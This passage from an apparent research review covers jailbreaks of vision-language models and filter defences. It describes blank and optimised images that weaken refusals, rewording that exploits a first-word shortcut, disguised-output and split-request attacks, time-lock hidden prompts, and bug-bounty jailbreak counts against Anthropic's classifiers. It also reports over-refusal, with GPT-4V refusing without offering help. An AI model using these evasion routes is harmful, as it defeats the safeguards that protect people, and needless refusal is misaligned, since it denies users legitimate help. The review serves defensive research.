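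| MM-SafetyBench, pictures with writing | 2.6% | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| FigStep | 0.5% | 59.0% | 58.8% |
| Average of seven tests | 12.4% | 50.4% | 44.8% |

Adding images had raised the average by 38 points, and ReGap reduced it by fewer than 6. ReGap helped most when the text was openly harmful and barely helped on FigStep, where the harmful content is in the image. On ShareGPT4V, a model related to LLaVA, the average fell further, from 39.5% to 30.6%. On MiniGPT-4, which the team could test only on HADES, it fell from 54.4% to 30.1%. The gap therefore seems to be a cause of the problem, but for LLaVA it explains only a small part, unless ReGap left in place the part of the gap that weakens alignment.

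### Recognising harm without refusing it

Researchers who accept the representation account still disagree about what an image does to the model. *VLM-GUARD* (2025) argues that it makes the model less able to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding a blank image raised the attack success rate against LLaVA from 15% to 34% on 100 harmful instructions. In a plot of the model's internal states, harmful and harmless requests were largely separate without the blank image and much more mixed with it.

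Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, think the model recognises that a request is harmful but still fails to refuse it. They object that some earlier studies had moved the harmful words from the text into the image, so nobody could tell whether the image or the new wording caused the failure. They therefore kept the text openly harmful. They found three distinct groups in the model's internal states: harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and harmful requests that it answered. Simple classifiers could tell the groups apart almost perfectly from the middle layers onwards. Many of the harmful answers also warned of danger or illegality, but the researchers found these warnings by keyword search, and a stock warning is weak evidence that the model recognised the harm.

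Their method, JRS-Rem, removes only the part of the shift that they link to failed refusals. Let $\mu_{\text{jail}}$ be the average state for harmful requests that the model answered and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ the average for those it refused. Then

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{jail}} - \mu_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{jail}} - \mu_{\text{ref}} \rVert}, \qquad s = (h - h')^{\top} d$$

where $h$ is the state with the image and $h'$ the state without it. The number $s$ measures how far the image has pushed the model from refusing towards answering. Suppose an image moves the state 3 units in the direction $d$ and 4 units in an unrelated direction that represents the contents of the photograph. JRS-Rem removes the 3 and keeps the 4. It acts only if $s$ is more than 0.2 of the total shift. Here the total is 5, so the ratio is 0.6 and the method acts. For ordinary requests the ratio is usually below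 0.1, so the method leaves them alone.

Wei and colleagues tested JRS-Rem and CMRM on LLaVA. The first three rows give attack success rates with generated pictures. RedTeam2K is another collection of harmful requests.

| Test | No defence | CMRM | JRS-Rem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HADES | 77.3% | 73.8% | 12.2% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 80.6% | 49.2% | 12.6% |
| RedTeam2K | 39.3% | 46.2% | 19.0% |
| ScienceQA (accuracy) | 64.0% | 45.2% | 64.0% |

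CMRM did far worse here than in its developers' own tests. Yang and colleagues also found it weak. It lowered the average attack success rate on their seven tests only from 50.4% to 45.2%, and the rate on FigStep rose. On ShareGPT4V, however, Wei and colleagues found that it cut the rate on one version of MM-SafetyBench from 73.1% to 12.3%. It isn't clear why these later results are so uneven, since Liu, Shang and colleagues had found that a correction estimated on one collection also worked on another.

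Successful attacks lie further along $d$, but this is expected because Wei and colleagues define $d$ by comparing answered with refused requests. Their interventions are better evidence. Fewer attacks succeeded as they removed more of the component along $d$, and when they pushed refused requests in the direction $d$, LLaVA answered between 67.7% and 80.1% of them harmfully.

The method helped LLaVA less when the text was vague and the harmful content was in the image. On that version of HADES, the success rate of attacks on LLaVA fell from 67.0% to 35.3%. Perhaps LLaVA sometimes fails to recognise harm in images, and restoring its refusals can't help in those cases. This is only a guess, because the other two models improved about as much as they had with openly harmful text.

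Nearly all this evidence comes from LLaVA and other older open models. In the *MTMCS-Bench* conversations, stronger models detected risks more often when given the image than when given the same context in words, which suggests that an image need not weaken a better model. But recent models can still be more vulnerable to images than to text. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that one attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 40.9% of the time through images and 10.7% through equivalent text.

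### Why pixels are easier to search than words

Images also let an attacker search for a working input in much smaller steps than text does. Swapping one text token for another has an effect that is hard to predict, and a series of swaps often produces obvious gibberish.

The colours in an image can change by tiny amounts. A photograph of 336 by 336 pixels contains 338,688 colour values. If a slight change to each value moved some internal score by a millionth, the changes together would move it by about 0.34, and a person might see no difference. A stored image has only 256 levels for each value, but the steps are small enough for methods that assume a continuous space.

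Qi, Huang and colleagues published an early study of this weakness in 2023, *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*. Yang and colleagues adapted its method to make the optimised images in their tests. LLaVA gave unsafe answers to 59.1% of requests with these images and 68.3% with related photographs from a web search, so optimising an image doesn't always make it more dangerous than an ordinary one.

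Two image encoders trained to treat altered and original images alike reduced the 59.1% to about 45%, and combining one of them with ReGap reduced it to 29.1%. The fine search space helps to explain attacks with optimised images, especially by people who have the model's weights, but not why an unoptimised blank picture also weakens refusals.

### When neither the picture nor the text is harmful

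In the VLSafe and HADES tests, the harm was clear from the text alone. Cross-modal harm, by contrast, arises only from the combination of text and image. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a field with power lines overhead and asks, "Where should I stand to get my kite really high?" The photograph and the question are each harmless on their own, but together they mean the model should warn the user about the power lines and suggest another field.

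To give that answer, the model has to notice the power lines and connect them with the kite, know that a kite string can carry current, and foresee what might happen. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) calls these abilities integration, knowledge and reasoning, and introduces a benchmark, SIUO, to test them. The user in this example means no harm, as in many of the benchmark's cases, but someone who wants to misuse a model could also split a request between the image and the text so that each looks innocent.

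Researchers at Fudan University and two other institutions wrote 167 of the SIUO cases by hand. With help from GPT-4o, they also produced 1,019 questions from 2,000 images and added the 102 that passed the checks. The cases cover nine areas, including self-harm, crime and privacy. The safety filters of two commercial services judged about 95% of the finished inputs harmless.

The team tested 15 VLMs on the handwritten cases, and people judged the answers. The best model, GPT-4V, answered safely 53.3% of the time, and 13 of the 15 scored below 50%. GPT-4V often refused without offering useful advice, so some of its safe answers wouldn't have helped the user. The AI-assisted cases were easier. Gemini 1.5 answered 74.5% of them safely, compared with 52.1% of the handwritten ones, according to an AI judge.

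*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes two ways in which models fail on SIUO. In the first, the model doesn't detect the important detail. For example, a user wants to invite a friend to play a piano duet "with both hands", and the picture suggests that the friend may not have the use of both, but the model writes a cheerful invitation. In the second, the model detects the detail but doesn't connect it with safety, as when it discusses a challenge to eat 1,000 burgers in 24 hours without mentioning the danger. Shifting the model's internal state might help with the second kind of failure, but it can't help when the model hasn't detected the detail.

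SIUO's main score rewards safe answers, so a model can raise it by treating everything as unsafe. *Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024) addresses this with MSSBench, a benchmark of 1,960 pairs of requests and images, half with safe scenes and half with unsafe ones. In the 2026 tests of EchoSafe, Qwen2.5-VL without a defence averaged about 55% across the safe and unsafe situations in MSSBench's conversational part. A model that treated every situation as safe would average 50%. *MCBench* (2026) extends MSSBench's approach to combinations of image, sound and text.

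### Tests that give the answer away

The rival account begins with a puzzle. Training on text alone sometimes made VLMs about as safe on image benchmarks as training on images and text. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, found a simple explanation: in many benchmarks the text already reveals what is dangerous about the image. If $J$ is a judge that labels an input safe or unsafe, the leak means that

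$$J(T, I) = J(T) = \text{unsafe}$$

for a text $T$ and an image $I$. A model can then refuse correctly without looking at the picture. The researchers applied a guard model to four benchmarks. On VLSafe, it labelled 91.35% of the pairs unsafe, and 91.08% were unsafe both as pairs and as text alone. On all four, the difference was less than one percentage point.

Hu and colleagues then built a benchmark without the leak. They generated harmful questions about images and had GPT-4o reword each one until the text looked harmless. After automatic and human checks, they had 2,241 image-question pairs. In the table, an answer counts as safe if the model refuses or gives a warning. SafeBench is one of the older benchmarks.

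| Model and training | SafeBench | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B, no safety training | 50.6% | 6.6% |
| LLaVA 7B, fine-tuned on text | 96.4% | 14.0% |
| LLaVA 7B, fine-tuned on images and text | 99.2% | 21.3% |
| LLaVA 7B, PPO on images and text | 96.4% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, no safety training | 87.2% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, fine-tuned on text | 98.8% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, fine-tuned on images and text | 100% | 78.4% |

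"No safety training" here means none beyond what the released models already had. Text-only training looks as good as the alternatives on SafeBench but falls behind them on VLSBench, which supports the view that older tests overstated how well text training carries over to images.

SafeBench and FigStep come from the same team, but Zong and colleagues found that text-only training barely protected LLaVA from FigStep. The results probably differ because SafeBench requests repeat the content of the picture in the text. If so, text-only training works when the text contains something the model can recognise as harmful.

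The Qwen2-VL results fit less well with the idea that text training doesn't carry over. Text examples alone raised the model's score by more than 50 points, and adding images to the training raised it by only another 11. However, part of the rise may be due to general caution. VLSBench contains no safe pairs, so a model that attached a warning to every answer would score 100%. On a sample of 200 cases, Qwen2-VL without safety training gave safe responses to 29.5% of the questions when it received no image and 16.0% when it received one. A high score therefore does not prove that a model has understood the picture.

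### Refusals that depend on wording

Training data can mislead a model in a similar way. VLGuard pairs harmless and harmful questions about the same picture, but Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Mirage* that a model could often tell them apart by their first word. More than 80% of the harmless questions began with the same word, and another word began only harmful questions.

Researchers tested whether LLaVA had learned this shortcut by rewording questions without changing their meaning. For the 7-billion-parameter version with mixed fine-tuning on VLGuard, the attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 55.0%. The over-refusal rate, which measures how often the model refuses harmless questions, rose from 4.5% to 91.8% after a single rewording.

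The 55.0% is the share of attacks in which at least one of three rewordings worked, so it overstates the rise. With one rewording the rate was 24.7%, still about a hundred times the original. Paraphrases without the crucial word remained ineffective, so the increase came from that word rather than from rewording in general.

Chen and colleagues propose machine unlearning instead of training on example refusals. One version trains the model to turn its internal representation of a harmful request into a random one, so the model has no standard refusal to associate with an opening word. The attack success rate was 10.2% after three rewordings, and the over-refusal rate was 7.6% after one rewording. But the model seldom refused harmful requests, and instead gave irrelevant answers to 94.0% of the original ones, which is safe but would confuse a user.

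The study shows that LLaVA learned a shortcut from one dataset. It doesn't show that all safety training produces such shortcuts, and it can't explain the effect of a blank image on models that were not trained on VLGuard.

### How to separate the explanations

The two accounts explain largely different observations, so both could be partly right.

| Observation | Shifted internal state | Misleading tests and training data |
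|---|---|---|
| A blank image makes LLaVA answer openly harmful text | Explains it | Doesn't explain it |
| Correcting the internal state restores refusals | Explains it | Doesn't explain it |
| Text-only training does well on SafeBench and badly on VLSBench | Doesn't explain the contrast, as both use images | Explains it |
| Rewording a question undoes training on VLGuard | Doesn't explain it, as the image stays the same | Explains it |
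| Models miss harm that arises only from the combination | Explains it only where the model recognises the danger | Explains it if training rarely required the model to combine the two |
| Stronger models are more cautious with an image than with a description | Counts against a general rule that images weaken safety | Compatible with it |

Most of the studies changed several things at once or tested only harmful requests. He et al. avoid testing only harmful requests by pairing each of two images with each of two requests, which gives groups of four. Adding a photograph of an open field and a question about wildflowers could turn the kite example into such a group.

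| | "Where should I stand to fly my kite?" | "Which wildflowers are these?" |
|---|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Warn | Help |
| Open field | Help | Help |

Suppose a test has four pairs of pictures and questions, with and without a kite and a power line, and only the pair that includes both calls for a warning. A model that always helps without warning gets three of the four right, as does a model that warns about every kite or one that warns about every power line. Only a model that combines the picture and the question gets all four right, so researchers should score complete groups instead of single answers.

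*MMJailBench* (2026) separately varies the framing of a request, the content of the image and the way the instruction reaches the model, so that their effects can be told apart. It also examines the internal states of one model.

A decisive experiment would combine these designs by training two copies of one VLM on the same safety examples, except that in one copy's data each opening word would appear equally often in harmful and harmless questions. Researchers would then give both copies openly harmful requests and groups of four like the one above, each with no image, a blank image, the real image and a written description of the image. They would repeat the tests with the jailbreak-related shift removed.

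If the shift is the main cause, a blank image should weaken refusals in both copies, and removing the shift should restore them. If misleading data are the main cause, the copy with balanced data should refuse openly harmful requests regardless of their wording or whether an image is attached. Its remaining failures should be in the groups of four, where the text alone doesn't show whether a request is harmful, and correcting its internal state should make little difference to them.

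## What a filter can and cannot judge from an output

Combinations like the kite and the power lines are hard for filters as well as for models, because the harm may not appear in the text that the filter checks. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of mushrooms and asks how to cook them, and the model answers, "Slice them and fry them in butter for ten minutes." This answer is harmless if the photograph shows button mushrooms from a shop, but it could kill someone if the photograph shows death caps. A filter that checks only the answer must give it the same score in both cases, because the text is identical.

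A better classifier can't fix this. If 1 in 100 users who receive that sentence sent a picture of poisonous mushrooms, an output-only filter will be wrong 1% of the time if it releases the sentence and 99% of the time if it blocks it. Many other outputs, such as a full set of instructions for a weapon, are dangerous whatever the input was, and the case for MLLM-Protector depends on outputs like these.

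Giving the filter the user's question doesn't help with the mushrooms, because the question is also the same. The filter needs the picture, or a description that mentions the right detail. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), a benchmark of everyday requests, tested three VLMs with captions in place of images. Captions didn't improve the safety performance of two and helped the third only slightly, because the danger often lay in small visual details that captions leave out. The test was of models, but a text-only filter given the same captions would lack the same details.

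A filter that receives both the picture and the text still has to judge what they mean in combination. He et al. cite a benchmark called VLSU, on which even models that could classify the picture and the text separately had difficulty judging them together.

### Reading the request with the answer

Harm can also be invisible in an answer when no image is involved. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, describes new attacks on the company's 2025 design, which had one classifier for the input and another for the output. Some succeeded because the model disguised its answer, occasionally so well that the answer made no sense without the prompt. Many other disguised answers can be understood on their own, and a better output classifier could catch those.

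Disguises also make a model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on science questions from GPQA fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another, which makes its answers less useful to an attacker. But the researchers worried about the gap between the two results, because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier. It first scores the prompt alone. Then, as the model writes, it scores the prompt together with the answer so far, updating the score after each batch of tokens. The software stores the computations for the prompt so it doesn't repeat them for every batch. The researchers could use their existing input classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 3.5, without special training for the new job. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the older pair, whose output classifier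 was a smaller model.

To compare the designs, Anthropic again paid outside attackers to look for universal jailbreaks, giving them eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half as much relevant detail as an unguarded model would give.

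Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in about 695,000 attempts on the older design, or 0.0187 per thousand attempts. On the exchange classifier, they found 2 in about 226,000, or 0.0089 per thousand. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find, by the attackers' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

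The rate fell by half, but the counts are very small. If the two designs were equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 finds about one time in four by chance. The tests also used different guarded models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first and Claude Opus 4 in the second. Sharma and colleagues don't expect this to matter much, because the 2025 study found that the classifiers provide most of the protection.

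### Screening cheaply first

A cascade reduces compute by running a larger classifier only on exchanges that a smaller one flags as suspicious. Many false alarms from the smaller classifier are acceptable because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. In Anthropic's version, the second stage was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first was a model about a third as large that used about a third as much compute.

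The first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost of the cascade is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

and the first stage accounts for about 77% of it. With newer classifiers and faster software as well, the whole system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier.

The weak point is that an exchange the first stage passes never reaches the second. The researchers therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal collections. Outside attackers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in about 569,000 attempts, or 0.0088 per thousand, almost exactly the rate for the exchange classifier. The vulnerabilities took 33 hours on average to find.

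No participant found a single attack that made the system answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. However, Sharma and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, using substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's rate therefore depends on the participants' skill and tools as well as on the strength of the system.

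### Reading the guarded model's activations

An external classifier has to process an exchange from scratch, although the guarded model has already processed every token of it. An activation probe reuses that work. It takes the model's internal numbers at each token and computes a weighted sum:

$$p(y = 1 \mid x_{1:t}) = \sigma\big(W^\top \psi_t(x_{1:t}) + b\big)$$

Here $x_{1:t}$ is the exchange up to token $t$, and $y = 1$ means that the whole exchange is harmful. $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at that token, which the best version takes from every layer of the model. Training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the weighted sum plus $b$ into a probability. With only two activations, 2 and 1, weights of 1.5 and −0.5, and a constant of −1, the total would be $3 - 0.5 - 1 = 1.5$, and the probability that the exchange is harmful would be about 82%.

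A probe takes very little computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Sharma and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The probe has to judge an exchange before it is complete, but its training labels describe the whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful later. A loss that counts every token equally pushes the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the opening, which is wrong for both. The researchers therefore averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token couldn't trigger a flag, and gave most weight to the places where the averaged score $\bar{z}_t$ was highest:

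$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is the same penalty for wrong predictions as in the 2025 streaming classifier, and $\tau$ controls how much more weight higher scores receive. With $\tau = 1$ and three averaged scores of −3, −2 and 4, the last receives 99.7% of the weight. The probe therefore incurs almost no penalty for rating a harmless opening as harmless, but a large one for a confident false alarm. This loss worked better for probes than the 2025 method of gradually shifting to the running maximum.

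On about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attackers, the attack success rate against the probe was about 1.4%. The probe did better than the smaller external classifier and nearly as well as the one based on Haiku 4.5, but it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests. The probe and the external classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than combining two external classifiers.

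The final system uses the probe in both stages. It monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the external classifier, after which the software combines their raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Outside attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system, the only one for which the paper gives a total. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak.

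| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Refusals on real traffic | Compute cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

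The fall in cost is much better established than the gain in robustness. If the first and last systems were equally vulnerable, there would still be about a one-in-seven chance that at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found across the two would be in the last. Anthropic also changed the guarded model, replaced four of the eight questions and altered the rewards between the tests.

The fall in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports an 87% drop from the 0.38% refusal rate in the 2025 study. But in the new study, the older design refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to computation if it were used to guard Claude Opus 4.

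Anthropic achieved this by making the filter partly dependent on the model. The probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its weights would be meaningless for a model with different internal representations. A company with six models would need a separate probe for each, although training them may take little compute. A company that uses someone else's model through an online service can't add a probe unless the provider exposes the activations. The external classifier still needs only the exchange as input, but without the probe it would have to check all traffic, which would take much more compute.

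### How well probes transfer

Anthropic argues that attackers will find a model's internal representations much harder to manipulate than its final output. Experience at Google DeepMind gives some reason for caution. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now uses on Gemini. These probes read only the input and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job.

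Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging scores across a long prompt can hide a few high ones. If 10 tokens in a prompt of 1,000 score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.94, which looks harmless. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed probes that use the highest score, or the highest average within a short window. This helped with length, but the probes also needed varied training data to handle other changes, such as conversations with several turns.

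Kramár and colleagues' cascade has two thresholds. The probe's decision stands if its score is very low or very high, and a language model decides the cases in between. When the language model handled 8% of cases, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the error bars were wide. However, they report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

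A small change to the input may also help a probe generalise. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes appending a 29-token classification instruction to the user's request and reading the activations at the end of the instruction. This consistently improved detection on benchmarks the probe had not seen in training. Instructions tailored to one benchmark transferred poorly to other kinds of request, so the paper recommends a broad instruction.

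### Detectors for vision-language models

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, ACL 2026) applies a related idea to images and text. Its detectors read a VLM's internal state at the last token of the request, usually in a middle layer. A small network reduces this state to 256 numbers, chosen to separate harmful from harmless examples.

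One detector, KCD, then compares the request with stored examples of both kinds. If $z$ is the list of 256 numbers, rescaled to a standard length, the score is

$$s = \lVert z - z^{\text{benign}}_{(k)} \rVert - \lVert z - z^{\text{malicious}}_{(k)} \rVert$$

where $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest example of each kind, with $k$ set to 50. If the 50th nearest harmless example is 0.9 away and the 50th nearest harmful one is 0.4 away, the score is 0.5, and a high score means the request is probably harmful. The other detector, MCD, summarises each dataset as a cloud of points and measures the distance to the nearest harmless and harmful clouds, allowing for their shapes.

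The researchers tested these detectors on a mix of text and image requests that included a type of attack missing from the training data. The table gives results for LLaVA. As with FlowGuard, the ranking score is the chance that the detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless request.

| Detector | What it reads | Ranking score | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Embeddings from a separate model | 0.617 | 18.0% |
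| JailDAM | Embeddings from a separate model | 0.789 | 27.1% |
| JailDAM with harmful examples added | Embeddings from a separate model | 0.915 | 24.4% |
| JailGuard | LLaVA's answers to altered copies | 0.778 | 35.3% |
| HiddenDetect | LLaVA's activations | 0.901 | 16.8% |
| KCD | LLaVA's activations | 0.977 | 10.1% |
| MCD | LLaVA's activations | 0.986 | 15.2% |

In Hua and colleagues' table, access to the guarded model's internals clearly helped detection, but the choice of training examples mattered at least as much. This is a weaker claim than their conclusion that good detection requires such access. JailDAM normally learns only from harmless requests, and adding harmful examples raised its score by 0.126 without any access to LLaVA. Moving from there to MCD added another 0.071. In a simpler test, one of the team's methods scored 0.977 with a separate model's embeddings and 0.994 with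 LLaVA's activations.

Training only on harmless requests also caused false alarms. When the researchers added unfamiliar harmless material, including questions about medical images, the share of JailDAM's flags that were correct fell from 94.9% to 56.9%. The new detectors failed on attacks spread over several turns until the researchers added five to ten such examples to the training data.

KCD and MCD add only about 4.0% and 5.5% to the time LLaVA takes to process a request. At the tested thresholds, however, both would block at least one harmless request in ten, which few services could accept. Hua and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold in practice, but they don't report how many attacks it would miss. Because the detectors score the request before the model writes anything, they can save the computation needed to generate an answer, but they can't detect whether that answer is harmful.

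### Who produced the refusal

A filter can also get credit for refusals that the model would have made anyway. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, published a way of separating the two in August 2026. When a guard model blocks a request, it returns a fixed refusal and the VLM never runs. Researchers can count those fixed refusals exactly, then count the VLM's own refusals among the remaining requests. The guard's share is

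$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{guard blocks}}{\text{guard blocks} + \text{model refusals}}$$

The researchers placed WildGuard, a text-only guard, in front of two open VLMs and sent each combination 100 requests per setting. They then calculated the guard's share of all the requests that either it or the VLM stopped. When the harmful request was in an image, the guard received only a harmless placeholder and blocked nothing, so its share was 0%. When the request came as disguised text, the guard blocked 28 to 30 requests and the VLMs refused another 34 to 44, so the guard's share was 41% to 45%. When the researchers gave the guard the plain request behind the disguise, it blocked 98 and its share was 99%. A deployed guard would never receive that plain request, but some test software makes it easy to supply by mistake.

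Another test shows that a system's total refusals can be a misleading measure of its guard. When harmful requests were placed in images, a system built on one VLM refused 91 out of 100 with a text-only guard and all 100 with a guard that can read images. The text-only guard produced none of those refusals, while the guard that reads images produced 99. The difference is clearer with Pixtral, a more compliant model. Attacks through images succeeded 60% of the time without a guard, about 60% with either of two text-only guards, and 2% with the guard that reads images.

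The text-only guards also passed 200 harmless image requests. They weren't misjudging the pictures, because the pictures never reached them.

These were laboratory tests of guards that check the input, and Zhang, Guan and colleagues say their design can't evaluate a check placed after generation. Evaluators could still use a similar method to separate an output filter's blocks from the model's own refusals. The researchers also examined other teams' test software and found that MLLM-Protector couldn't benefit from seeing the plain request, because it reads only the model's output. ECSO could benefit, and when they gave it only what an attacker would send, the largest effect they had measured for it fell from 63 percentage points to 3 and was no longer statistically significant.

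### Undecidable programs and harmless parts

Better classifiers and more context can reduce a filter's errors, but some theoretical work suggests they can't eliminate them. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) first considers answers that contain computer programs. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can always decide from a program's text whether its behaviour belongs to a given class, unless the class includes every possible behaviour or none. A filter that tries to permit or block programs by what they do will therefore sometimes fail to classify them correctly.

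The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. It also doesn't rule out a filter that is right about nearly all the programs people request, or one that blocks every program it can't check.

For answers of limited length, they use a different argument. Suppose a filter permits the word "rose" and forbids the word "tulip". If the user and the model have agreed to swap the two, "rose" means "tulip". A filter that sees only the answer can't know whether such an agreement exists. If it must block every answer that might be a disguised forbidden one, it has to block everything. In their notation, the set $P$ of permitted answers can only be

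$$P \in \{\varnothing,\ \Sigma^n\}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty set and $\Sigma^n$ contains every answer up to length $n$.

The proof assumes that the model can apply any reversible disguise correctly and that the user may know how to undo it. Claude Opus 4's lower scores under disguise suggest that real models only partly meet the first assumption. Glukhov and colleagues say this strict result doesn't apply to filters that see the prompt and the answer together. An exchange classifier can look for the agreement in the prompt, although a sufficiently complicated agreement may be hard to recognise.

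Reading whole exchanges doesn't help a filter when the harm is spread over several of them. Suppose a school's filter blocks complete essays but permits single paragraphs. A pupil could get a complete essay by asking for each paragraph in a separate conversation, and no single exchange would break the rules. Glukhov and colleagues show that a user can assemble a harmful output from harmless parts in the same way.

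The danger is limited because the user must know which parts to request and how they fit together. Users would learn nothing from a model that supplied only single letters, for example, because they would need to know the whole text already. An operator can also look beyond single exchanges, and Glukhov and colleagues recommend ordinary security measures such as monitoring users and controlling access.

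### Filters with less computing time than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, examine filters that do much less computation than the model. Their main theorem concerns filters on the prompt. It uses time-lock puzzles, which anyone can create quickly but which take a set amount of work to solve. One such puzzle asks for

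$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

This means squaring $r$ repeatedly, $t$ times in all, and keeping only the remainder after division by $n$. Each step needs the result of the one before, so using more computers doesn't speed it up. The puzzle's creator knows the prime factors of $n$ and can take a shortcut.

A model with time for $t$ steps can uncover a message locked this way, but a much faster filter can't. Ball and colleagues prove that for some models there are harmful prompts that such a filter can't distinguish from innocent ones. They assume that nobody without the factors has a shortcut, and they use a model specially built to solve the puzzles. They acknowledge that this model is contrived, but reply that flaws in computer security have looked contrived before, citing a 2016 attack on the Ethereum network in which thieves took more than $60 million.

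Ball and colleagues' theorem about outputs applies even to filters with more computing time than the model. It needs other assumptions, namely that a malicious model hides harm in normal-looking answers and that neither the model nor the filter can consult the measure that decides what is harmful. They point out that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem matters for harder cases. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

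They conclude that filters can't make AI systems safe without access to the model's internals. The theorems show only that no efficient filter of this kind can guarantee safety for every possible model and every possible definition of harm. A filter could still stop most harmful outputs from an ordinary model, or force attackers to spend weeks on each success.

Neither paper's results cover activation probes. Glukhov and colleagues left out methods that use internal states, and the filters in Ball and colleagues' theorems have no access to them. A probe reads the model's activations after the model has done its own computation, so it might detect a hidden message that a faster external filter cannot uncover in time, but neither paper shows this.

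## What each defence costs users and operators

Even a filter that checks the whole exchange will sometimes block a harmless one. Models with built-in alignment or dynamic defences also refuse some harmless requests. The effect on a service depends on what share of its exchanges are harmful.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

As an invented example, suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, 1 in 10,000 of them harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones. Of the 1,000 harmful exchanges, the filter blocks 950 and misses 50. The other 9,999,000 exchanges are harmless, so even a low false-positive rate can produce far more than 950 false alarms. If $\pi$ is the share of exchanges that are harmful, $r$ the share of those that the filter catches and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

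$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Correct blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | about 5,000 | 950 | 16.0% |
| 0.38% | 37,996 | 950 | 2.4% |
| 2.4% | 239,976 | 950 | 0.4% |
| 10.1% | 1,009,899 | 950 | 0.1% |

The two lowest rates match the refusal rates Anthropic reported for real traffic, which were 0.05% for its final system with a probe and 0.38% for the usable version of its 2025 classifiers. Nearly all real traffic is harmless, so these figures should be close to false-positive rates. The two higher rates come from running FlowGuard and the detector KCD on test sets.

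Even at a false-positive rate of 0.05%, about five blocks in six are mistakes. The filter would need a rate of about 0.0095%, or one false alarm in roughly 10,500 harmless exchanges, for half its blocks to be correct. Benchmark precision can hide this problem because, on a test set where half the exchanges are harmful, the filter with a false-positive rate of 0.38% would be right in 99.6% of its blocks.

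A filter can be worth using even if only a small share of its blocks are correct. An operator might accept annoying 5,000 users to block 950 answers that would have helped people build weapons, but might not if those answers were mostly insulting captions. Rewriting the answer or checking it a second time would also make each false alarm less disruptive. The same arithmetic applies to a model's own refusals, so a fair comparison of defences needs results on harmless requests as well as attacks.

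### Side-by-side results without a price

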